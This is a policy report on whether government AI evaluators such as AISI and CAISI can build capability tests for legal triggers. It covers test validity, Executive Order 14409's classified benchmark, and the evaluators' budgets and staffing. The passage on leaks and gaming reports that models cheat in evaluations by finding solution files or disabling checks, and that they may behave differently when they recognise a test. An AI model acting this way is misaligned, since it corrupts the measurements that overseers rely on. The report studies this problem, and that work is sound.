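# Can government AI evaluators build and maintain capability tests that obligations depend on?

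## What must a capability test do before an obligation can depend on it?

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give an AI model to find out what it can do, such as answer questions about virology or break into a computer network. Companies and academics have long used such tests to compare models. Governments have run them too since 2023, because some of the abilities that make a model useful also make it dangerous, and nobody can tell from a model's design whether it has them. Some laws, government orders and company safety policies now attach consequences to what a model can do. They do this through triggers, which are rules under which a measured fact about a model, such as a test result, starts a duty, a restriction or an official status. The US executive order of June 2, 2026 and the EU's AI Act both contain triggers.

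A research test can be useful even if it is rough. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on research on more than 30 systems to show how fast abilities are growing, and the institute states that it did not intend to compare particular models or developers. An error in one model's score barely changes such a trend. A test that triggers an obligation has a harder task because it must determine, by a set date, which side of a threshold a particular model falls on, and the model's developer has money at stake and lawyers to question the result.

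In October 2024, AISI proposed in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* to identify capability thresholds that should lead to action, tie each one to a set of tests, and define in advance which results would cross the threshold. In the same post, it judged the science too young for outside testers to certify that a system is safe. A month later, AISI wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests were not "government safety certificates".

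### The kinds of test

Question sets are the simplest capability tests. Testers ask a model many questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. AISI's private biology and chemistry sets each hold more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. By late 2025, the best models scored well above both.

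In a capture-the-flag task, the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps to find a piece of text, the flag, that the testers have hidden in a computer system. Finding the flag proves success, so a program can score the task. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must chain together many steps of an attack on a simulated network, as an intruder in a company's systems would.

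Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people do a task. One group uses the model, another uses ordinary tools such as internet search, and testers compare the results. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Such trials come closest to measuring the harm that a rule about weapons is meant to prevent, but they are slow and expensive. Question sets are quick, but a good score doesn't show that the model can help someone make a working pathogen.

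### The public bodies and their guidance

AISI is a research organisation inside the British science department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Its US counterpart started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Most of its work so far appeared under the name CAISI, so it is simplest to keep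 that name. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Other agencies handle classified work, and the most relevant here is the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

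AISI, CAISI and the AI Office also meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which has ten members. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, reports that the members agreed on several principles. Testers should decide the purpose of an evaluation before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. The members left open whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Research can proceed without a risk model, but a test that triggers an obligation needs one because the obligation exists to prevent that harm.

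The Network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July and is careful but narrow. It deals with existing automated tests and excludes building new tests, interpreting results, agent tests and uplift trials, though the Network notes that many of its practices carry over to agents. A government that wants a cyber trigger has to build agent tests and interpret their results, so the guidance doesn't cover the hardest part. The Network plans to give agents particular attention next. CAISI's own draft, released for comment in January 2026 through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, does cover agent systems, but only through automated benchmarks. NIST described consistent practices in the field as only beginning to emerge.

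### What a wrong result costs

Suppose a rule delays the release of any model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts at a certain type of network attack, and testers estimate the success rate from 100 tasks.

Model A would succeed 46% of the time over the long run but happens to score 52, which is a false alarm. The developer loses three months of sales, and security teams have to wait to use the model to find holes in their own systems, at an assumed cost of $100 million. Model B would succeed 54% of the time but scores 48, which is a missed danger. The model goes on sale without extra safeguards and criminals use it, causing an assumed $900 million in damage. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can copy and run, nobody can recall it.

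With 100 tasks, a score near 50 carries a standard error of about 5 points. If officials have no other evidence, a score of 48 therefore leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that the model's true rate is 50% or more. Letting the model out costs about a third of $900 million on average, or $300 million. Holding it back costs about two thirds of $100 million, or $67 million. Officials should hold it back, even though it scored below the line. More generally, they should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds

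F / (F + M),

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. Here that comes to 10%, and it moves the working line from a score of 50 down to 44. The lower line catches more dangerous models and also more harmless ones. Only a better test reduces both errors together: with 400 tasks the standard error halves, and the working line can rise to 47%.

The arithmetic is easy because the costs are invented. In practice, M is the number people argue about, and they can't get it from a test score alone.

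### Seven requirements

A trigger-grade test is a capability test good enough for a trigger to depend on its result. It must meet seven requirements. Some are old principles of measurement, some appear in evaluators' published guidance, and some follow from what a legal duty requires.

| A trigger-grade test must | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|
| measure the danger that the rule is about | Measurement theory and evaluators' guidance |
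| be precise near the threshold | Measurement science asks for stated uncertainty; the stress on the threshold is an inference from the needs of a trigger |
| bring out close to the model's full ability | Evaluators' guidance on tests of best-case performance |
| have headroom | Evaluators' guidance |
| keep its answers secret and resist gaming by the model | Evaluators' guidance |
| let another team repeat it from the record | Evaluators' guidance and the EU's code of practice |
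| finish within the time the decision allows | An inference from the needs of a trigger, with support from AISI's practice |

**The test must measure the danger itself.** Measurement theorists call this validity. Psychologists worked out its main forms decades ago, and *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) applies their ideas, including those of Cronbach and Meehl (1955) and Messick (1995), to AI. Its example is someone concluding that a model can reason because it solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The test has content validity if the problems cover what reasoning involves, and criterion validity if scores on them correlate with scores on an accepted measure of reasoning. For a rule about biological weapons, evaluators would check whether the questions cover the hard steps between an idea and a working pathogen, and whether models with higher scores also give novices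 more help in uplift trials. AISI ran a check of this sort when it tried out some model-written protocols in a laboratory to see whether it could rely on its marking rubric.

A capability test needs broad coverage because models' abilities are uneven. AISI reported in 2024 that performance differed greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low ability in the others. Testers who want to automate marking tend to choose tasks that a machine can mark, and NAAIMES warns that a convenient proxy may then replace what they meant to measure.

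**Precision near the threshold.** The invented example showed how the number of tasks limits precision, but their difficulty matters too. A task that every strong model solves, or that none does, gives almost no information about which side of the threshold a model is on. A test that triggers an obligation needs many tasks of about the difficulty at which the rule starts to apply, whereas a research test does better with an even spread. In February 2026, NIST used 22 models and three popular benchmarks to show how a regression model can estimate each task's difficulty and the uncertainty of the overall score. But Keller, Steed and Bergman complained in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a CAISI post, that some presentations of benchmark results still leave out error bars.

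A capability test must measure something close to the most a model can do. Getting a model to show this, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and more computing power, is called elicitation. If testers do it poorly, they will miss dangers, because a more patient criminal will get more out of the same model. One way to improve results is a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools and breaks up its tasks. On SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering problems, AISI found that the best scaffolds, which outsiders had built, raised average success by almost 40% in late 2024. A test before release therefore has to anticipate what other people will manage to do with the model afterwards. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it was far from being able to claim it had found the most a model could do.

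Elicitation can also overstate a model's capability, and may cause a false alarm, if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score. NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score. Scoring fewer tasks makes the result less precise. In a set of 100 tasks, about 25 are left for scoring, which doubles the standard error to 10 percentage points for scores near 50%. A government test would need several hundred good tasks to keep tuning and scoring separate and still produce a precise score.

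A test needs **headroom**, which is the distance between the best current score and the hardest thing the test can measure. When headroom runs out, the test is saturated, and strong models all score about the same. A saturated test could in principle still show that a model is over a fixed threshold. But most dangerous-capability tests measure something easier than the danger itself, because a direct test would be dangerous. Once every new model passes the easier test, passing it no longer shows whether a model has the dangerous capability. Officials also need warning before a model reaches a threshold. AISI recommended giving partial credit and splitting hard tasks into smaller steps, so that testers can track progress towards a threshold that no model has yet crossed.

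**The test must resist leaks and gaming.** A model that saw the answers in training will score above its real ability, and private questions reduce that risk. During the test, a model may cheat by looking up the answer online, finding a solution file that the testers left behind, or disabling the check that it is failing. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models may also behave differently when something in the task suggests a test, and a model may recognize a test without saying so. High scores on public benchmarks help developers sell their models, but a developer gains from a low score when a high one would trigger an obligation.

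**The test must leave a record that another team can use.** A developer facing a costly duty will dispute the score, and whoever settles the dispute needs more than a headline percentage. NAAIMES advises testers to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and to record the exact versions of the model and test code, the provider and all the settings. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires reproducible evaluations. Some of this record can't be published, because private test questions are useful only while they stay private, and some biological and cyber material is hazardous. Canada's institute proposes that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That works for research, but when a test result triggers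 an obligation, someone outside the original team would still need clearance to see everything and rerun the test.

A capability test must produce its result before a model's release if the result is to inform the decision to release it. In a 2024 post, AISI described three levels of testing that it was still working towards. Light automated tests would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard tests, with hand-made elicitation and some probing by experts, would take one to two weeks. The deepest tests, which can include uplift trials, would take several weeks. To save time, AISI writes and approves its experiments and drafts the report before the model arrives. It left open how far a light test can replace a deep one, and where it would give false reassurance. An agency with two weeks to decide will have to rely mostly on automated results, but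 the same post advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

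## Which official decisions already rest on a government test?

Hardly any official decisions are publicly known to rest on a government test. The US government has come closest with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order directs security agencies to test the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to designate models above a threshold as "covered frontier models". The agencies have published neither the tests nor the threshold.

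### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out the process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop "a classified benchmarking process" within 60 days. They consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, which takes part through the director of NIST.
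2. The agencies determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. "Such a determination" belongs to the NSA's director, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
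4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Steps 3 to 5 make up a voluntary framework, which the agencies had to design within the same 60 days. Everything was due by August 1, 2026.

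The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to outside partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If the partners then have the model for a few weeks before the public does, officials get more than 30 days with it before public release. That would leave time even for the several-week tests that AISI has described. But the period is "up to" 30 days, so it could also be much shorter.

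The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model for that reason.

The status imposes no obligations. The order bars agencies from treating section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence or preclearance, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer can't use the order to challenge its classification, though it can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned Congress that major developers might stay out, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The status can also help defenders, because another part of the order tells CISA to help public authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and similar bodies get cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

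The order is unclear about who sets the threshold and who applies it. "Such a determination" comes just after the clause about the threshold, so on the plainest reading the NSA's director sets the threshold, and the order names nobody to decide whether a particular model is above it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026) read the order as having the agencies determine the threshold and the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

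On any of these readings, the government's civilian testers have a small role. The order doesn't mention CAISI. NIST's director has a say in how the agencies build the tests, but the order doesn't list the Commerce Department among those the NSA's director must consult. The agencies are to share the test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order doesn't provide for publishing them.

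### What the government has released since August 1

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that on August 3 a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline but wouldn't describe it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't specify whether the framework is secret. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios described the threshold as classified too, which goes slightly beyond the order's wording but matches what the agencies have done.

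Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. According to three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House had no plan to publish it, so companies, researchers and allied governments outside the process would have to guess how it worked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, and that attendees have since relied largely on memory.

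Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not make clear what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. This definition does not set a threshold on a test. "State of the art" compares a model with its rivals, so the standard changes whenever someone releases a better one, and "national security risk" requires judgment. The classified tests may make the definition more precise. But a month later, Axios' sources still listed the definition among the unanswered questions. One of them said the government was, in effect, telling companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

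The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Axios reported that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. This gap is odd in a rule about dangerous capabilities, because nobody can recall these models once they are released. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on August 5 that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

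Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. For the 30 days, the framework limits employees' access to the model and calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This makes the test more valid, because testers see nearly the same model that customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix whatever the testers find.

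Fortune (2026) wrote on August 6 that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models were included, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Little had changed by September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model is public knowledge only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview. He called the process "productive". It is unknown whether Astra met the threshold.

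In October, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the term still had no public definition, and the government doesn't appear to have released one since. As of December 2026, the public doesn't know the threshold, the tests or which models, if any, the NSA has found to be covered.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI was already testing models before release and publishing some of its findings when Trump signed the order. Within days, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 9 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI kept testing internally. The same people said some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought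 the order had directed a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, on June 26. He supported a role for the NSA, but asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside it and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that published findings help other researchers and companies. He cited reports in which CAISI had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

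The halt was only partial. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on July 16. The assessment came out quickly, while Moonshot was still planning to release the weights by July 27. CAISI (2026) also produced a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using data as recent as July 17. It covered the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and compared the model with earlier American and Chinese ones.

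Both assessments concern Chinese models, while the framework reportedly covers the leading products of American developers. The government was therefore still willing to publish on models outside its own review process. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that even these reports had become narrower. In an August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, he complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's own AI Action Plan it was supposed to study them and publish as appropriate. He asked for the specific reason officials had blocked CAISI's assessments and requested a reply by September 1.

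By November, the center had "stopped publishing its research", according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials also told the AP that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The statement about research is too broad if it includes guidance. On October 16, the center joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.) On November 24, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until February 22. It covers uplift trials, which the international network's July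 guidance had left out. CAISI can evidently still tell others how to test, but outsiders can't see the results of its own tests on American models.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Test questions have to stay private to be useful, and a full account of how a model broke into a network could teach someone else to do it. Testers also see trade secrets, and developers would be less willing to hand over unreleased models if they expected details about them to be published later. If the precise threshold were public, a developer that wanted to avoid the status would know how low a score to aim for.

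A columnist writes in Semafor's *View* that the process is really meant to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both cyberattack and cyberdefence. If so, officials have reason to keep the results from foreign governments as well as criminals.

These arguments are much stronger for test questions and attack methods than for the rule itself. Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that under export controls the government has long published the encryption key lengths or computing performance at which controls applied, so companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes the same for AI, with a public screen based on computing or capability, backed by secret tests.

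The comparison works better for computing than for capability. A company can look up the length of an encryption key or how much computing it used for training, but it can't tell whether its model would pass a test it has never seen. A public description of the worrying ability would still help. For example, if officials wrote that they were concerned about models that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, developers could run their own tests, and Congress could judge whether the threshold was sensible.

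The main problem with secrecy is that mistakes are harder to find. A classified test can be imprecise or elicit abilities poorly, like any other test, and testing agents adds to the difficulty. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that a check on the final result can show success even when the agent made a huge mistake on the way, and that only the full record of its steps reveals this. Researchers who doubt the result of a public test can ask for that record or run the test again. Only people with clearance can do so for a classified test, and the order doesn't require anyone independent of the deciding agencies to try.

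This drawback can be avoided if an outside team with clearance repeats the classified test, which it could do without revealing anything to the public. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres for the job.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a good hidden test from no test at all. Semafor's columnist, who is relaxed about the arrangement, suspects that the government has little to hide yet because the science is too young. The vague definition that Axios' sources described fits that suspicion, but it would also fit a rigorous classified benchmark that the officials in the room weren't allowed to discuss. A test can still trigger obligations if its questions are secret, but it's hard to see how developers or Congress could rely on it when they can't confirm that it works.

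CAISI's July assessments suggest that a testing body can report its findings and how the model compares with others while keeping its questions private. For models under the order, even a short notice giving the date, the version tested, the threshold and the outcome would be a large improvement.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In mid-2026, the government also restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to De Mooy, officials used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks. These consequences were much heavier than any in Executive Order 14409, so it matters whether a test score decided them.

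A test score could have decided the two interventions only if officials had set a threshold beforehand and would have let the models through had they scored below it. There is no public evidence that officials set one. Both interventions took place in the eight weeks when agencies were still writing the framework, and De Mooy reports that the process was then informal, without published criteria or fixed timelines. In her view, it had no legal basis beyond government pressure and the companies' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She is a critic of the arrangement, and her remark about the companies' motives is an inference. But the legal tool used in Anthropic's case also suggests that a score did not decide it. Officials used export controls, while the order describes a voluntary process and disclaims any power to require preclearance. The Congressional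 Research Service likewise treated the suspension of an Anthropic model as a separate approach from the order's assessments.

Tests probably played some part in the decision. The Congressional Research Service described the suspended model as "showing advanced cyber capabilities", and somebody must have measured or observed those. CAISI was still testing models internally in June. Government results, Anthropic's own results or both may have persuaded officials that there was a problem. That is a reasonable use of evidence, and a test used this way doesn't need to be as reliable as one that triggers an obligation, because officials can weigh a doubtful score against everything else they know.

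Based on public information, officials appear to have decided these cases by judgment, possibly informed by test results. Outsiders cannot tell how a different score would have changed the outcome, or why one company faced a shutdown and the other a limited release. Officials may have applied a classified threshold without disclosing it.

### Europe, Britain and the developers' own thresholds

European Union law ties obligations to a model's capabilities. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators can assess with technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve, as it does under the reported American definition. The European Commission can also put a model in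 this class by its own decision, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to regulators. Axios contrasts the reporting duty with the lack of any public reporting process in the American framework.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a developer is complying when the developer's information isn't enough. The Office may demand access to the model, including source code, and bring in independent experts. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines since August 2, 2026.

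Under the EU AI Act, a government test can start a legal duty, but the duty can also start without one. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can check that figure against its own records before anyone has tested the model. The developer may then argue that its model is an exception, and the quality of capability tests could then matter a good deal.

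In Britain, no statute appears to impose a duty based on an AISI test result. AISI's findings can lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards or a minister to act, but performing alarmingly well on AISI's tests doesn't change a model's legal status.

The capability thresholds that companies declared crossed in 2026 were ones they had set themselves. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest cybersecurity risk level, and OpenAI both defined that level and judged that Astra had reached it. The government also reviewed Astra, but its findings, unlike OpenAI's, are not public.

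The administration's more recent plans also leave the checking largely to companies. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. At a meeting on December 3, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones the White House announced depends on a government test.

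## Do public evaluators have the people, the money and the stability?

AISI has the staff and money for a serious testing programme, although it has lost its parent department and changed its senior managers since 2025. CAISI has respected specialists, but its budget is between a sixth and a ninth of AISI's, and it has had no permanent director since July 2026.

The British figures are official. The science department, which housed AISI until July, covered the institute's staff and testing in its annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026). AISI gives its yearly funding on its website and its pay scale in a recruitment notice, the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*. Most of the CAISI figures come from outsiders. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants CAISI to have more money, set out the center's budget in 2026. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*,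 an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, compared the size of AISI and CAISI in the middle of the year.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams; DSIT, July 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's total; Transformer, mid-2026 |
| Yearly budget | £66 million, about $88 million; AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan; IFP, fiscal 2026 |
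| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers, plus pension; AI Security Institute, undated | Up to $195,200 on the standard federal scale, more under special rules; IFP, 2025 scale |
| Testing | More than 30 models; DSIT, July 2026 | More than 40 evaluations, as of May 2026 |

The two testing counts may not measure the same thing, because DSIT counts models and CAISI counts evaluations. An evaluation could be one model in one subject, so a team that tested the same model for cyber and biological risks might count it twice. Neither count measures how much work went into a test. A few days of automated questions and a laboratory trial lasting several weeks could each add one to the total. Dividing the budgets by these counts therefore wouldn't show that CAISI tests more cheaply.

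### How far the staff stretch

CAISI's size can be estimated from its budget. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including a $195,200 salary. It adds 10% for other overheads, then a further 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. On those assumptions, $15 million would support about 33 people and $10 million about 22. The estimate of 33 is consistent with Transformer's statement that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff.

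Those people can't all build tests, because CAISI also manages voluntary agreements with developers, studies foreign models, writes guidance and, in theory, coordinates other agencies' work on AI risks. If half its staff worked on testing, about 16 people would have to cover cyber security, biology, chemistry and everything else. A trigger-grade test also needs a second team that can repeat the result, and CAISI would probably struggle to find one.

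AISI's technical staff cover a lot of ground too. Besides chemistry, biology and cyber attacks, they study:

- developers' safeguards against misuse
- alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended
- control, meaning how people can oversee models that don't
- models' ability to act on their own
- AI's influence on people's views
- how society can withstand the effects of AI.

If 100 people were spread evenly over these nine areas, which they probably aren't, each area would have about 11. That looks like enough for a good cyber test, but staff would be stretched if ministers wanted official results in several areas for every major release.

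IFP assumes that a finished test can run for many years before it needs major changes, so most of the engineering work comes at the start and the builders can later switch to running tests. This looks optimistic, because models had already outscored the experts on AISI's private biology and chemistry questions by late 2025. If the builders have to keep replacing tasks that have become too easy, they can't switch to running tests, and CAISI would need more people than IFP estimates.

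### Why the budget comparisons differ

Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November, the Associated Press put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, first in a report carried by ABC News and again in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Both comparisons can be right, because CAISI has two sources of money and AISI has two published budget figures.

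Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which funds federal technology projects. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so counting half of it toward 2026 brings that year's total to about $15 million.

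AISI's own figure is £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. DSIT gives a different one: £240 million for AISI over the four years from April 2026, which averages £60 million, or $80 million, a year. The two comparisons then work out as follows:

- $88 million ÷ $15 million = 5.9, which is "almost six times".
- $80 million ÷ $10 million = 8, which is "about one-eighth" the other way round.

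The journalists may have done their sums differently, but these figures reproduce both results.

A third comparison overstates the gap because it sets several years of British funding against one year of CAISI's. *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of Satariano and Mozur's New York Times report, compares £360 million of British government money, about $480 million, with the roughly $10 million that CAISI would receive that year, a ratio of 48 to one. The article gives no period for the British money, but it must cover several years, since AISI's annual funding is less than a fifth of that amount. The total may be the sum of £120 million for the institute's first three years and £240 million for 2026 to 2030, though that is a guess.

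As of December 2026, the eightfold comparison is probably the better one. The loan covered a period that ended on September 30, and in November the AP still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million. The White House had asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but that was only a request. Losing the loan would cut CAISI's funding by a third, equivalent to about 11 of the 33 posts in the estimate above.

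AISI's money is more secure but may not be growing. DSIT's £240 million averages £60 million a year, which is 9% less than the £66 million on AISI's website, even before accounting for inflation. The two figures may cover different things, because DSIT's is part of its research and development budget and AISI could have other income. Even so, DSIT describes the £240 million as "continued investment", and there is no sign in these figures of an expansion to match the number and ability of new models.

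AISI spends some of its money on outside researchers rather than its own testers, through more than £15 million in grants. It also has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion, but it shares those machines with other users, so the £1.5 billion should not be counted as part of its budget.

IFP also calculated that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on its AI evaluation center as Britain does. This figure reflects political priorities more than need, because a test costs about the same to build in a large country as in a small one.

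### Recruiting against the developers

AISI pays technical staff well by civil service standards. It adds a "technical allowance" to a base salary, and at the top of the scale the allowance is almost half of the total:

| AISI level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000 to £75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000 to £95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 |
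| 5 | £105,000 to £115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000 to £135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. The allowance doesn't count towards this, so the contribution at level 7 is about £21,600, or 15% of total salary. Salary and pension together come to about £167,000 ($222,000).

The top UK salary alone, £145,000, is about $193,000. The top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the standard US federal scale, paid $195,200 in Washington in 2025. Without special rules, the two governments' maximum salaries are therefore almost the same. IFP argues that CAISI would have to pay its senior researchers and team leads more than that to compete with industry. NIST has separate pay authorities for senior scientists that would allow this.

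Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, acknowledged at a House hearing in July that hiring for government is hard in general, and harder still for people who can test AI models, because they could easily earn more in the private sector. His answer was to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", which he agreed would take more resources.

Pay rules may be the main obstacle to narrowing the pay gap at AISI, whereas CAISI also lacks the money. Suppose AISI employs 100 technical staff at an average salary of £110,000, the middle of its scale. With pensions, they would cost about £12.8 million a year before employer taxes and overheads, which is only a fifth of the institute's budget. Raising their salaries by half through the allowance would add £5.5 million, or about 8% of the budget. That would strain the budget, but AISI could find the money if civil service rules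 allowed it to pay so much. At CAISI, raising the salaries of 33 people by half would cost more than $3 million, or about a fifth of its funding even with the loan.

CAISI and AISI both attract people who could work for developers. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. Satariano and Mozur report that he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. These are a few prominent cases, so they don't show how often government loses such candidates to other employers.

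AISI offers recruits some things that are scarce elsewhere. Its staff work with several developers' models before release, have direct contact with the prime minister's office, and can do research without pressure to ship a product. They can also publish, which matters to researchers who may want to return to a university or company, because others judge their work by their papers. CAISI could once offer something similar, but the halt to its public assessments since June must have made the job less attractive to such researchers.

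AISI can also hire people of any nationality, although everyone needs a basic security check and it strongly prefers candidates who could pass a stricter one. Classified tests would shrink that pool, because their builders would need higher clearance. The institute is also inviting researchers whose ideas don't fit its current work, with a focus on problems more than a year away. This is weak evidence that it can fill its existing teams, since an employer that couldn't would be unlikely to send such an invitation.

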